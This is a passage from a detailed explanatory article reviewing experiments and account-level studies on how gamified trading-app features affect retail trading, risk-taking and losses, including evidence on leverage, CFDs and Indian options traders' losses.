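Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 3,000 people in 2022 and found that users of apps with more of these features traded more often and were more likely to buy products beyond their appetite for risk. The survey couldn't show whether the features were the cause, so the regulator ran an experiment and has since studied real accounts.

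For *Digital engagement practices* (2024), Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues recruited 9,140 people in the UK through an online panel, about half of whom used trading apps. Each received 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50p in real money, and divided them among three funds and six companies' shares. For the next five minutes, prices changed every five seconds. Participants could trade, paying a fee of 2 percent of each trade's value, or switch to a second screen and earn a penny each time they correctly copied a short string of letters and numbers.

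All nine investments had the same expected return, and nobody could predict their movements. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, leave it alone and spend the five minutes typing.

One group used a plain version of the app, and each of the others had one added feature:

- a pop-up message about a recent price move, with a new one every fifteen seconds, which appeared on the typing screen as well as the trading screen
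- a 70 percent chance of winning 1,000 points with each purchase, where more points meant a better chance in a £10 prize draw
- a leaderboard of the traders with the highest returns
- prices that flashed green when they rose and red when they fell

The prize draw was worth an average of a tenth of a penny per participant. The table shows how each group differed from the group with the plain app.

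| Feature | Trades made (plain app: 13.6) | Strings typed (plain app: 15.1) | Trading return (plain app: 22.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | +1.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 points |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6 | −3.1 | +1.0 points |
| Leaderboard | +0.6 | −2.2 | 0.0 points |
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 points |

Notifications raised the number of trades by 11 percent, and points raised it by 12 percent. The leaderboard led to a small rise in trades that was not statistically significant, although people who saw it bought 6 percent more shares. Flashing prices had no effect on trading, but people who saw them opened the information on past performance and risk 10 percent less often.

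No feature made participants' final portfolios significantly riskier. People with the plain app ended with 30 percent of their shares in the riskiest investments, and those with notifications, points or a leaderboard ended with 1.6 to 2 percentage points more, which could be chance. During the five minutes, however, notifications raised the share of trades in the riskiest investments from 36 percent to about 39 or 40 percent, and points raised it to 38 percent. The notifications mentioned only medium- and high-risk shares, which may explain their effect, but the points didn't favor any investment.

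### A loss too small to see

None of the differences in trading returns was statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the features were harmless, because the experiment was far too small to detect the loss one would expect.

Each additional trade went with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower. Notifications led to 1.5 extra trades, so they should have cost about 0.15 points. But prices moved at random, and returns varied between participants with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. With roughly 1,800 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

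28.6 × √(1/1,800 + 1/1,800) ≈ 0.95 points.

Researchers usually don't call a difference significant until it is nearly twice its standard error, which here means about 1.9 points. The expected loss is less than a tenth of that. The regulator would have needed more than half a million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The measured effect of notifications, a loss of 1.3 points, is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about half a point.

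The experiment did detect a loss in the typing task, where earnings depended much less on luck. All four features reduced the number of strings people typed, by between 8 and 25 percent. Participants earned a penny a string, so notifications cost the average participant 3.8p, nearly 8 percent of the 50p stake. The extra trades, at 0.1 percent of the stake each, would have cost less than a tenth of a penny. Almost all of the measurable cost of notifications therefore came from people typing less while they paid attention to the app.

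Some of the drop in typing may reflect the experiment's design, since the pop-ups also interrupted people who were typing. But the other three features appeared only on the trading side, and they reduced typing too. Participants may also have found trading more fun than copying out letters and thought it was worth a few pence.

LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game* summarizes a June 2024 study of returns outside the laboratory, which covered 1,419 app updates by 17 American brokers between 2018 and 2021. Retail traders' cumulative return was 28 percent lower after updates that added game elements than after updates that fixed bugs. That is a very large difference to attribute to features that raise trading by a tenth in experiments. Brokers also choose when to release an update, and may have added game elements when markets were already overheated.

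### Points and lists in Ontario

The British experiment followed a similar one in Canada, where points had a much larger effect. For the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), 2,430 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money to invest in six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks. The larger their final balance, the more real money they earned. One group received points for buying or selling. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran the experiment, the points were worth at most 7.5 cents. People who received them made 39 percent more trades than people using a plain version of the platform.

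Gathergood and colleagues suggest that their effect was smaller, at 12 percent, because they charged a fee on each trade and the Canadians didn't. If so, the Canadian figure may be the better guide to apps that charge no commission. The rewards also differed, since the Canadian points turned directly into money and the British ones only improved the odds in a draw. Neither reward was worth more than a few cents, so both results are surprising if points are seen as payment.

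Another group in the Canadian experiment saw a list of the most heavily traded stocks. They made no more trades than people without the list, but were 14 percent more likely to buy and sell the stocks on it. Robinhood's Top Movers list seems to have had the same effect, but the Canadian evidence is stronger because participants were randomly assigned.

A second Canadian experiment, described in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, found the same pattern with social features. It used 3,509 people, with about 700 in each group, and promoted certain stocks each week. One group saw the promoted stocks in a feed of posts by fictitious traders, and put 12 percent more of its trading into them than the control group did. Another group could see and copy the trades of a "high performing" trader, and put 18 percent more into them. A third saw only a table of how many people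 had bought and sold each stock, and did not shift its trading toward the promoted stocks.

None of these features increased the number of trades. The trader whom people could copy made 22 trades, compared with an average of 18 in the control group, but participants still didn't trade more overall. However, they had to enter each copied trade by hand, and the effect may well be larger in real apps, which can copy trades automatically.

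### The puzzle of leaderboards

The second Canadian experiment also tested a leaderboard that ranked people by their weekly returns. People who saw it made 2.5 fewer trades, a statistically significant fall of 14 percent, although the researchers had expected it to encourage trading. The British leaderboard produced a small, statistically insignificant rise in the number of trades and a significant rise in the number of shares bought.

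Looking for an explanation, the Canadian researchers found that people near the top and bottom of the leaderboard traded less, while those in the middle traded more. Perhaps the leaders wanted to protect their position and those at the bottom gave up. But the experiment didn't assign positions at random, and there may be a simpler explanation. People who put everything into one stock and leave it there make few trades and tend to finish near the top or the bottom, which could produce the same pattern without a leaderboard.

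The two leaderboards also worked differently. The British one showed rankings while people traded, in a hurried five-minute session. The Canadian one gave people a new rank each simulated week, and half of them took more than twelve minutes to finish the task. This evidence doesn't show whether a leaderboard on a real app would increase or reduce trading.

### Badges, confetti and the people who like them

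*Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, describes a randomized online experiment that separated the effect of badges and confetti from self-selection, the tendency of keen traders to choose gamified platforms. Badges and confetti raised trading volume by 5.17 percent on average. The researchers attribute 30 percent of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms to these features and 70 percent to self-selection.

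The logic of the split needs three quantities:

- A is the trading of people who prefer a gamified platform, when they use one
- B is the trading of the same kind of people on a plain platform
- C is the trading of people who prefer a plain platform, when they use one

If everyone used the platform they liked, the gap between the two would be

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The first bracket is the effect of the features on people who like them, and the second is the difference between the two kinds of people. Brokers' records contain A and C but rarely B, because people who like game elements tend to use apps that have them. An experiment can measure B by assigning people to platforms regardless of preference and asking which kind they prefer.

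*Research shows gamified investment sites have risks for novice investors* (2024), a University of Toronto release about the study of nearly 1,000 participants, associates a preference for the gamified platform with 12.5 percent more trading. The figures are consistent if that 12.5 percent is the difference between people who prefer the gamified platform and people who don't. Setting C at 100 makes B 112.5 and A about 117.7. The features then account for 29 percent of the total gap of 17.7, and self-selection for 71 percent. Gathergood and colleagues instead interpret the 12.5 percent as the features' effect on people who like them, which is harder to reconcile with the published split.

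If the same proportions held for real apps, comparing one broker's customers with another's would exaggerate the effect of these features more than threefold. The proportions may differ, though, because the experiment tested badges and confetti, and we can infer little from it about an app that combines them with alerts, lists and free shares. Even if self-selection plays a large role, the apps may still be partly responsible. A playful app might draw someone into trading who would otherwise have left the money in a savings account, and an experiment in which everybody has to trade can't measure that.

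Badges may affect risk-taking more than confetti does. *Gamification and influencers in finance* (Broihanne, 2023) tested them separately in a laboratory, where participants divided their money between a risky asset and a safe one over sixteen periods. Falling confetti and encouraging messages didn't change how much risk people took. Badges did, although they were worth nothing. People who could earn a badge for holding a risky portfolio put more into the risky asset, and people who could earn one for a safe portfolio put more into the safe asset.

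### Who responds most

Several of these studies found stronger effects among people who know less about investing. Kalda and colleagues found that the phone had a greater effect on less experienced investors, and Arnold and colleagues found the same for messages and leverage. In Chapkovski and colleagues' experiment, people with less financial knowledge were more likely to prefer the gamified platform.

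The British experiment measured financial literacy with three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification. About 13 percent of participants answered no more than one correctly. The table converts the published regression results into percentage changes in the number of trades.

| Feature | Low financial literacy | Medium or high literacy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | +23% | +9% | +17% | +4% |
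| Points and prize draw | +28% | +10% | +18% | +6% |
| Leaderboard | +28% | +1% | +9% | −1% |
| Flashing prices | +16% | −2% | +3% | −4% |

The difference by literacy was statistically significant for the leaderboard and flashing prices, the two features that had no significant effect on the number of trades among participants overall. An average can therefore hide a sizeable effect on a vulnerable minority. The difference between women and men was significant for notifications and points.

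Gathergood and colleagues tested how the effect of each of the four features on the number of trades varied with literacy, gender, age, income, financial resilience and gambling-like behavior. That makes 24 tests, and they did not tighten the threshold for significance to allow for so many. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, and they found five. Some of these differences are probably real, but any one of them could be a fluke. The result for literacy is the more convincing, because it held when the researchers allowed for age and gender.

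Arnold and colleagues, by contrast, found that messages raised leverage more among men. They measured the leverage of trades by customers who had chosen to open a CFD account, and the women among those customers may not be typical of women in general. The other study counted the trades of a panel with equal numbers of men and women, who had all been given money to trade with. Notifications could make women trade more often and men borrow more for each trade, but neither study tested both outcomes in the same people.

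The evidence on age is more consistent. Arnold and colleagues found a stronger effect on leverage among younger customers. In the British experiment, every feature except flashing prices led people aged 18 to 34 to finish with riskier portfolios, although there was no significant effect on participants as a whole.

### When an alert helps

Alerts can help because few people can watch the market all day. Someone who owns six stocks and wants to sell any that falls sharply can rely on alerts instead of constantly checking prices, and may do better as a result.

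Chapkovski and colleagues found that alerts about price trends helped investors with accurate beliefs learn, but reinforced the mistakes of those with inaccurate beliefs. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Gathergood and colleagues describe, participants traded a single asset whose price changed every five seconds, and received an alert whenever it moved in the same direction three times in a row. When past changes did not predict future ones, the alerts were useless, and some participants rightly ignored them. Others wrongly believed that the price was due to reverse, so they sold after rises and bought after falls.

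According to the University of Toronto release on the published study, some participants tended to sell investments that had gained and keep those that had lost, a common and usually costly habit called the disposition effect. An alert about a rise made these participants nearly 32 percent more likely to sell, and an alert about a fall made them nearly 38 percent more likely to hold. Knowledgeable investors were nearly 36 percent more likely to buy after an alert about a rise. The same alert can therefore raise engagement in both groups while leaving one better off and the other worse off.

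Robinhood customers mostly sold after rises and bought after falls, like the participants in the experiment who were mistaken about the price. But Moss found that retail trading was no less informed afterwards. Real prices don't follow a rule set by an experimenter, and selling after a 5 percent jump is sometimes sensible. An alert is most likely to help people who have already decided how to respond to it.

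### Warnings and lessons

If mistaken beliefs make alerts harmful, teaching people about investing might protect them. Khapko, one of the researchers in the Toronto study, recommends better financial education over restrictions on design. Two recent Italian trials put education into the trading app.

*Digital engagement practices in trading apps* (De Paola, 2025) is a registered trial by the Bank of Italy and the University of Calabria, with a planned sample of about 900 master's students. Each student decides how much of a notional €1,000 to put into a fictitious crypto-asset that is equally likely to double or become worthless. The investment gains nothing on average, so the only reason to buy it is a taste for the gamble. One group receives game-like messages meant to boost confidence, a second receives the same messages with a reminder of the risks, and a third receives neither. Comparing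 the first two groups tests whether a warning can offset gamification. The trial was due to end in February 2026, and its registry entry lists no results.

*Pop-ups Pay Off* (Iannotta, Hartinger and Agasisti, 2026) reports results from an experiment with 704 undergraduates at an Italian university. Two groups received a short introduction to investing and then played a twenty-round game that imitated a trading app, with rewards that depended on how well they did. One of these groups also saw pop-ups during the game about common mistakes, including trading too much, following the crowd and holding on to losing investments. A third group received no introduction and did not play the game.

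Two weeks later, the students who had played the plain game scored between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation higher on financial knowledge than the third group. Those who had also seen the pop-ups scored about half a standard deviation higher than the third group, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 69th. Both groups also chose portfolios with a better balance of return and risk. But only 488 of the 704 students completed the study, and they may have been the ones most interested in the subject.

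The pop-ups interrupted people while they traded, as a broker's notifications do, but were meant to make them think about the trade. Students who saw them took more risk during the game, although their stated attitudes to risk hadn't changed. Iannotta and colleagues interpret this as better use of financial knowledge, since the portfolios were also more efficient. The same result might disappoint a regulator who hopes warnings will keep beginners away from risky assets.

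## How extra trading turns into losses

In experiments, notifications, points and badges raised trading by 5 to 39 percent. Whether this harms customers depends on what the extra trades cost them. They pay a commission or a spread on each trade. The asset they buy may do worse than the one they sold to pay for it, or than the cash they were holding. They may also borrow to make the trade, or choose a product on which people like them lose money on average. Zero-commission apps removed the commission, but customers can still lose money in all the other ways.

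### The price of turnover

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, compared with 16.4 percent for the average household and 17.9 percent for the market. The average household replaced three-quarters of its portfolio each year.

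The households favored shares of small companies and of companies that looked cheap, which did well in those years, so comparing their returns with the whole market's understates how far they fell short. LeCompte's *The Lure of Trading?* reports that, after adjusting for this preference, the average household fell short by 3.7 percent a year and the most active fifth by 10.3 percent. Barber and Odean attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, which leads people to trade on opinions that aren't worth the cost of acting on them.

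That cost has since fallen a long way. As a rough rule,

yearly cost = turnover × cost of selling a holding and buying another.

Suppose a 1990s customer held positions of $2,000 and paid a $20 commission on each order. Selling one position and buying another cost $40, or 2 percent, so replacing the whole portfolio four times a year cost 8 percent. A customer today who pays no commission and trades $100 shares at two cents worse than the midpoint between the bid and ask prices loses 0.04 percent on each switch, or 0.16 percent a year at the same turnover. At that rate, the customer would have to replace the whole portfolio about 160 times a year to fall 6.5 percentage points behind the market, as the households that traded most did.

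For shares in large companies, then, the cost of trading no longer explains a gap of that size. It can still matter for low-priced shares and for options, which are Robinhood's largest source of trading revenue. In a hypothetical example, someone who buys a share at $2.02 and sells it again at the quoted $1.98 loses 2 percent, as much as the old commissions took. Buying an option at $1.10 and selling it at the quoted $1.00 loses 9 percent.

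Free trading also doesn't improve people's choices. *Does it Pay to Pay Attention?* (Gargano and Rossi, 2016), a working paper on about 11,000 accounts at an American broker, compared the shares customers bought with those they sold. When customers had paid little attention before trading, the shares they sold beat the shares they bought by about 0.8 percent over the next three months. On a $1,000 switch that is $8, compared with 40 cents for the spread in the example above. The losses after herding episodes are larger, at 4.7 percent in twenty days. The losses Barber and Odean found that came from commissions have mostly gone, but those from poor choices may not have changed.

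### Looking and trading

Engagement includes both opening the app and trading on it, and the two can have opposite effects. *Does It Pay to Pay Attention?* (Gargano and Rossi, 2018) found that investors who paid more attention to their accounts did better, both on their whole portfolios and on individual trades.

The working paper uses the broker's records from January 2013 to June 2014, which list every page each customer opened and the number of seconds spent on it. Half of the customers never traded in that time, and the median customer logged in on 6 percent of days. The researchers calculated each customer's Sharpe ratio, which is the portfolio's return above that of a safe asset, divided by the portfolio's volatility. A customer whose attention was one standard deviation above average had a Sharpe ratio about 7 percent higher.

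People may simply enjoy looking at an account that is doing well. To deal with this, Gargano and Rossi compared each customer with the same customer at other times, using an equation of the form

later return = γ × (attention today compared with the past month) + δ × (recent trades) + customer's average + month's average.

The customer's average accounts for lasting differences in skill, and using later returns prevents past success from producing the result by itself. γ was positive, and a one-standard-deviation rise in attention preceded returns 0.38 to 0.62 percent a year higher, depending on whether the returns were one, two or three months ahead. But δ was negative, so at a given level of attention, customers who traded more earned less.

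An app may therefore help customers by bringing them back to read about their holdings, but it may hurt them if it turns each visit into a trade. The benefit of attention also has a limit, since more of it had no detectable effect among the fifth of customers who were most attentive on average. An app built for frequent visits would produce customers like these.

This evidence offers only limited support for engagement. Nobody assigned attention at random, so the better returns may arise because a share that has begun a long rise attracts a customer's attention and then keeps rising. The researchers attribute the better returns to purchases of shares that were already doing well. The average customer's Sharpe ratio was only 1.3 in a period when the market's was 2.6, so a 7 percent improvement left even attentive customers far behind an index fund.

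Investors also log in for pleasure, not just for information. *Attention Utility*, by Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, found from login records that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their shares that they already know. These extra logins affect how they trade.

### What leverage does to a fair bet

Leverage magnifies the gains and losses on a trade, and it also multiplies the trade's cost relative to the customer's own money. The customer pays the spread on the whole position, so at twenty-to-one leverage, a spread of 0.04 percent costs 0.8 percent of the customer's own money. Ten such trades cost 8 percent of that money, before any gains or losses from price changes.

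Even without costs, leverage makes the typical result worse. Suppose a price moves twice, and each time it is equally likely to rise or fall by 4 percent. A customer starts with $100 and puts all of it into the position each time.

| Leverage | Two rises | One rise and one fall | Two falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $108.16 | $99.84 | $92.16 | $100 |
| 5 to 1 | $144 | $96 | $64 | $100 |
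| 20 to 1 | $324 | $36 | $4 | $100 |

A rise and a fall can come in either order, so the middle result is twice as likely as each of the others. The bet is fair, so the average is $100 in every row, with one customer in four gaining enough to offset the losses of the other three. Those three end with less than they started with, and at twenty to one most of them lose nearly two-thirds of their money or more.

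Regulators publish the share of people who lose money on a product, but the amounts lost are better evidence of harm. A product on which 75 percent of people lose could still be a fair bet, and the share of losers doesn't measure how much they lose.

### British accounts compared by app

*Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), the Financial Conduct Authority's Occasional Paper 66, links trading, leverage and losses using real accounts. The researchers obtained records from several of Britain's largest trading apps for 176,159 customers who had held more than £100. The records cover seven months between November 2021 and November 2022. The researchers also matched 61 percent of the customers to their credit files, which they used to estimate income.

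They sorted the apps by how many engagement features each had, such as leaderboards, frequent notifications and preset amounts for investing or leverage. Low-feature apps had at most one, medium-feature apps two to four, and high-feature apps five or more.

| Median customer | Low-feature apps | Medium-feature apps | High-feature apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades a month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Visits a month | 6 | 8 | 20 |
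| Minutes on the app a month | 12 | 13 | 44 |
| Largest portfolio value | £13,348 | £852 | £1,255 |
| Yearly income after tax | £43,839 | £34,596 | £33,654 |

According to the paper's summary, the median customer of a high-feature app made seven times as many trades. That is 0.7 trades a month compared with 0.1, or about five trades in seven months compared with one, so the exact multiple depends partly on rounding. Neither customer trades heavily. The averages differ more, at 15 and 1 a month, because a minority of customers trade often. People who used CFDs averaged 54 trades a month.

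Gathergood and colleagues counted a customer's combined loss on investments sold as large if it was more than 2 percent of the customer's income over the period, or £426 for someone on the median income. About 10 percent of customers on high-feature apps had a large loss, compared with 7 percent on low-feature apps and 4 percent on medium-feature apps. After adjusting for age, gender and how long the account had been open, the gap between high- and low-feature apps widened from 3 percentage points to 4.8. Low-feature apps had many more long-standing accounts, and large losses were more common in those accounts.

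The measure favors people who don't sell, because they can't record a large loss however far their shares fall. On low-feature apps, 60 percent of customers closed no position at a gain or a loss, compared with 31 percent on high-feature apps. The measure also ignores large gains, which active traders would have more of. But average returns on the investments people sold were also lower on high-feature apps, by 1.3 percent of income, so large gains did not make up for the losses.

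Measuring losses against income has the opposite effect, because it understates how badly the high-feature accounts performed for each pound invested. Based on the figures in the table, the median customer of a high-feature app had to lose about 31 percent of their largest portfolio to pass the threshold, compared with about 4 percent for the median customer of a low-feature app. Measuring against income does, however, give a fairer picture of the damage to household finances.

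### What the product control may hide

The researchers then accounted for whether each customer had used CFDs and whether they had used cryptocurrencies. The gap in large losses shrank from 4.8 points to 0.8, and the gap in returns disappeared. CFD use was associated with a 10-point higher chance of a large loss, and cryptocurrency use with a 0.6-point higher chance.

The features may be nearly harmless and the products may do the damage, or the features may do harm by leading people to the products. An invented example shows why the calculation is consistent with both explanations.

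Suppose 15 percent of people who trade CFDs suffer a large loss, and 5 percent of people who don't. On a plain app, 10 in 100 customers trade CFDs, so 6 percent of customers have a large loss. On an app full of features, 50 in 100 trade them, so 10 percent do. The 4-point gap disappears if we compare CFD traders on one app only with CFD traders on the other, and do the same for everyone else.

The records fit two explanations for the extra 40 CFD traders equally well. They may have chosen the app because they already wanted to trade CFDs. In that case the features did nothing, the adjusted figure of zero is right, and CFD trading is a confounder, something that makes the features look harmful when they aren't. Or they may have come to buy a few shares, and alerts and preset leverage drew them into CFDs. In that case the features caused the whole gap, and CFD trading is a mediator, a step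 between the features and the loss, so controlling for it hides the harm.

In the British data, none of the low- or medium-feature apps offered CFDs or cryptocurrencies. Some customers may therefore have bought these products simply because they were available, and might have done so on a plain app that offered them. Among customers whose app offered them, 67 percent had used cryptocurrencies and 21 percent CFDs.

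Self-selection could also account for part of the gap, as it did for 70 percent of the difference in trading that Chapkovski and colleagues measured. A good test would compare customers who saw the features with customers who didn't, all on the same app and all able to trade CFDs. Gathergood and colleagues asked the companies for any such tests, but none had run one by the end of 2022.

The researchers built an index of eight warning signs, adapted from studies of problem gambling. The signs include trading more than once a day, opening and closing a position within a day, regular trading at night, and investing while three months behind on a debt. When the researchers included each sign separately in the calculation, the effect of CFD use on the chance of a large loss fell from 10 percentage points to 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. This result again has two possible explanations.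 Either CFDs are harmless to people who trade them calmly, or they do their harm by encouraging this kind of trading.

Customers with more warning signs were more likely to have a large loss, even after adjusting for CFD and cryptocurrency use. Compared with customers who had no signs, those with three or four were 28 percentage points more likely to have a large loss, and those with five or more were 54 percentage points more likely. Customers with five or more signs made up 0.7 percent of customers on high-feature apps and almost none on other apps.

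These accounts give mixed support to Barber and Odean's finding about turnover. Customers who traded more than once a day had lower total returns, including gains and losses on investments they still held, by 13.6 percent of their income. Those who replaced their whole portfolio at least seven times did 4.3 percent of income worse on investments they had sold, but 8 percent better on those they still held. Their combined result was indistinguishable from other customers'. The two groups overlap and the calculation tries to separate them, so neither group's result shows the full effect of being an active trader.

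### The apps in the middle

Apps with a medium number of engagement features don't fall between the other two groups, although one would expect them to if the features caused the losses. The next table gives differences from low-feature apps, adjusted for age, gender and account age. Returns are percentages of income, and large losses are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Medium-feature apps | High-feature apps | High-feature apps, also adjusted for CFD and crypto use |
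|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large loss | −1.6 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| Return on investments sold | −0.2 (not significant) | −1.3 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Return on investments still held | −12.7 | −4.2 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Total return | −12.9 | −5.5 | +1.3 (not significant) |

Customers of medium-feature apps had the worst total returns but the fewest large losses. Their small portfolios help explain why large losses were less common. The median customer had a portfolio of £852 and would have had to lose nearly half of it for the loss to count as large.

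The poor total returns came almost entirely from investments customers hadn't sold. Only 8 percent of these accounts were more than three years old, compared with 53 percent on low-feature apps, so many customers had probably bought near the market's peak in 2021 and were still holding when prices fell. The researchers adjusted for the age of the account but couldn't see when customers had bought each investment. People on high-feature apps traded more often, so they were still holding fewer old investments that had lost money.

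Counting features is also a poor way to measure how strongly an app encourages trading. In the regulator's experiment, notifications raised trading by a tenth and flashing prices had no effect, yet each would count as one feature. The middle group's results show that apps differ in other ways, enough to outweigh the effect of a few more features, though they don't show that the features are harmless. The gap between the high- and low-feature groups could be due as much to those other differences as to the features.

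### What happens after an app update

Following the same apps over time avoids some of these problems, because a broker's customers change less from one week to the next than they differ from another broker's. *Three Essays in Gamification, Innovation, and Cybersecurity* (Yelagin, 2025) examined what happened when 17 American brokers introduced 142 gamification features. This is the study LeCompte summarized, which found that retail returns were 28 percent lower after gamified updates than after bug fixes.

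Yelagin found that retail returns became lower and more volatile, while the rest of the market benefited. Retail orders became less "toxic", meaning less likely to come from someone who knew more than the market maker filling them. That reduces the market maker's risk, and Kovbasyuk (2024) notes in *Gamification of Stock Trading*, a set of comments on an earlier version of Yelagin's paper, that spreads narrowed. Kovbasyuk also notes that the features made existing retail traders trade more intensively but didn't bring in more of them. Market makers pay brokers for poorly informed orders, so the pattern fits the incentives described at the start. It fits less well with Moss's finding that Robinhood's alerts left retail trading about as well informed as before.

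The weakest part of the study is how it identifies gamification. Yelagin classed an update as potentially gamified if the developer's notes contained any of these words: design, color, font, notification, referral, reward or leaderboard. A new font therefore counts the same as a prize draw, and so would a redesign that made risk warnings clearer. Kovbasyuk suggests using a language model to classify the notes instead. Random errors would make the measured difference too small. But words like "design" may also mark major releases, which are hard to compare with bug fixes.

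Kovbasyuk raises further doubts about the measurements. Identifying retail trades by the fractions of a cent in their prices may capture only some kinds of trade, and less experienced people may have joined the market during the period. Yelagin also measured volatility by squaring each return without first subtracting the average return.

The timing of the updates is also a problem, because the brokers released 1,419 of them in the four years studied, about one a day. The days after one broker's gamified update were usually also the days after another broker's bug fix. Public trading records don't name the broker, so they can't show whether the people trading had the updated app. A single broker's new feature would need an enormous effect on its own customers to lower returns across all retail trading by more than a quarter.

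However, the difference in money may be modest. If retail traders earned 1 percent after a bug fix, a return 28 percent lower after a gamified update would be 0.72 percent. The study is evidence that gamified updates were associated with worse returns, but the 28 percent figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of what the features cost traders.

### India's options traders

People who buy and hold shares can all gain, because companies earn profits. With options and futures, one trader's gain is another's loss before costs, so after costs traders as a group must lose. Newall and Weiss-Cohen (2022), in *The Gamblification of Investing*, identify high-risk derivatives and high-frequency share trading as two kinds of investment that lack investing's usual advantage over gambling.

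India shows how large the losses can become. Options trading there grew rapidly from 2021, helped by a rising market, cheaper trading, contracts that expired every week and trading platforms built for phones. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study by India's market regulator, used records from fifteen brokers that serve about 90 percent of individual derivatives traders.

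| Year to March | Traders | Share who lost money | Combined net loss | Average net loss per trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 90.2% | ₹408 billion | ₹96,000 |
| 2023 | 5.8 million | 91.5% | ₹657 billion | ₹113,000 |
| 2024 | 8.6 million | 91.1% | ₹748 billion | ₹87,000 |
| 2025 | 9.8 million | 90.9% | ₹1,118 billion | ₹114,000 |
| 2026 | 7.9 million | 87.7% | ₹917 billion | ₹117,000 |

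The latest year's loss is roughly $10 billion, and options accounted for 92 percent of it. About 88 percent of options traders lost money, compared with 66 percent of futures traders. About 59 percent of trading in options on share indexes took place on the day the option expired, when a small move in the index can multiply the option's price or make the option worthless.

Traders paid about ₹250 billion in brokerage fees, exchange charges and taxes in the latest year, which was 27 percent of their net loss. The other 73 percent went to whoever was on the other side of their trades, partly through the spread. Before costs, 82.1 percent of traders had lost money. Costs wiped out the gains of nearly 440,000 more, according to Outlook Money.

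Professional firms trading with their own money took 62 percent of what individuals lost before costs, and the ten busiest of these firms earned three-quarters of that. Among these firms and foreign investment funds, those that used trading algorithms made nearly all of the profits, although Patankar and Rath counted a firm as algorithmic if it placed even one order by algorithm in a year.

Trading more made losses much larger but only slightly more common. About 86 percent of people with turnover under ₹100,000 a year lost money, and the group's average loss was around ₹2,700. Among people with turnover above ₹10 million, 90 percent lost money, and the group's average loss was around ₹490,000. This second group made up a fifth of all traders but had 82 percent of the losses.

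Many of the traders who lost money could not easily afford to. Among traders in the sample with income data, about three-quarters declared less than ₹500,000 a year, and this group bore 53 percent of the losses. If the average loss in the whole sample applies to them, they each lost roughly ₹80,000, or at least a sixth of a year's income.

Experience doesn't seem to help much. Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that about 90 percent of people who lost money two years in a row and kept trading lost again the next year. That is close to the loss rate for all traders, so people who continued after two bad years had not learned to win, and those who quit were not only the worst traders.

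An alert or a prominent button might lead someone to trade options instead of shares, and this evidence shows what they could lose as a result. It does not isolate the effect of app design.

### Loss rates in other countries

Patankar and Rath also collected loss rates from earlier studies and regulators elsewhere.

| Country and product | Who the figure covers | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|
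| Brazil, share-index futures | Day traders who kept going for more than 300 days | 97% |
| European Union, CFDs | Retail accounts, figures published in 2018 | 74–89% |
| France, CFDs and currencies | Retail investors over four years | 89% |
| United Kingdom, CFDs | Clients in an earlier review by the regulator | 82% |
| South Korea, share-index futures | Retail day traders | about 75% |
| Australia, CFDs | Retail investors in the 2024 financial year | 68% |
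| United States, currencies | Retail accounts in a typical quarter | about 67% |

In Taiwan, 3,470 people who day-traded futures lost an average of 61,500 Taiwan dollars after costs. The average loss in the European CFD figures ranged from €1,600 to €29,000. Australian CFD investors lost more than A$458 million in the 2024 financial year, including A$73 million in fees. Only 1.1 percent of the persistent Brazilian day traders earned more than the country's minimum wage.

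The percentages cover very different lengths of time, which matters when the average result is a loss. Luck can hide a steady loss for a few months, but it tends to even out. If a trader's results in each quarter are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance of being behind after n quarters is

Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(p)),

where p is the chance of losing in one quarter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p at 67 percent, the chance of a loss over a whole year is 81 percent, and over four years it is 96 percent. Real traders quit, change their habits and sometimes lose everything at once, so the formula is only a guide. But it shows that the American currency figure and the much higher Brazilian one could describe equally bad bets.

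### Limits on leverage

Britain limits the leverage that CFD brokers may offer retail customers, with caps ranging from 5 to 1 on shares to 30 to 1 on major currencies. A 3.3 percent move against the customer wipes out the stake at 30 to 1, compared with 20 percent at 5 to 1.

Customers still borrow heavily within these limits. In the accounts that Gathergood and colleagues studied, the median CFD position had leverage of ten to one, and 40 percent had twenty to one. At least half the positions must therefore have been in something other than individual shares. Among CFD users who closed any position, 64 percent lost money overall, compared with 82 percent in the regulator's earlier review. The limits may explain some of the fall, but the newer figure covers only seven months and includes the same customers' gains and losses on other investments.

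The share of customers who lose money is a poor measure of a leverage limit, because a limit could prevent most of the damage without changing that share. In the coin-toss example above, three in four customers lost money at every level of leverage, but those with one rise and one fall lost $64 at twenty to one and $4 at five to one. A proper test would compare the amounts lost by customers whom the limit affected with the amounts lost by similar customers who had never borrowed so much.

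India took a different approach, starting in November 2024. Its regulator raised the minimum contract size, made buyers pay the full price of options upfront, required more collateral from sellers on the day an option expires, and let each exchange offer weekly contracts on only one index. The government had raised the tax on these trades the month before.

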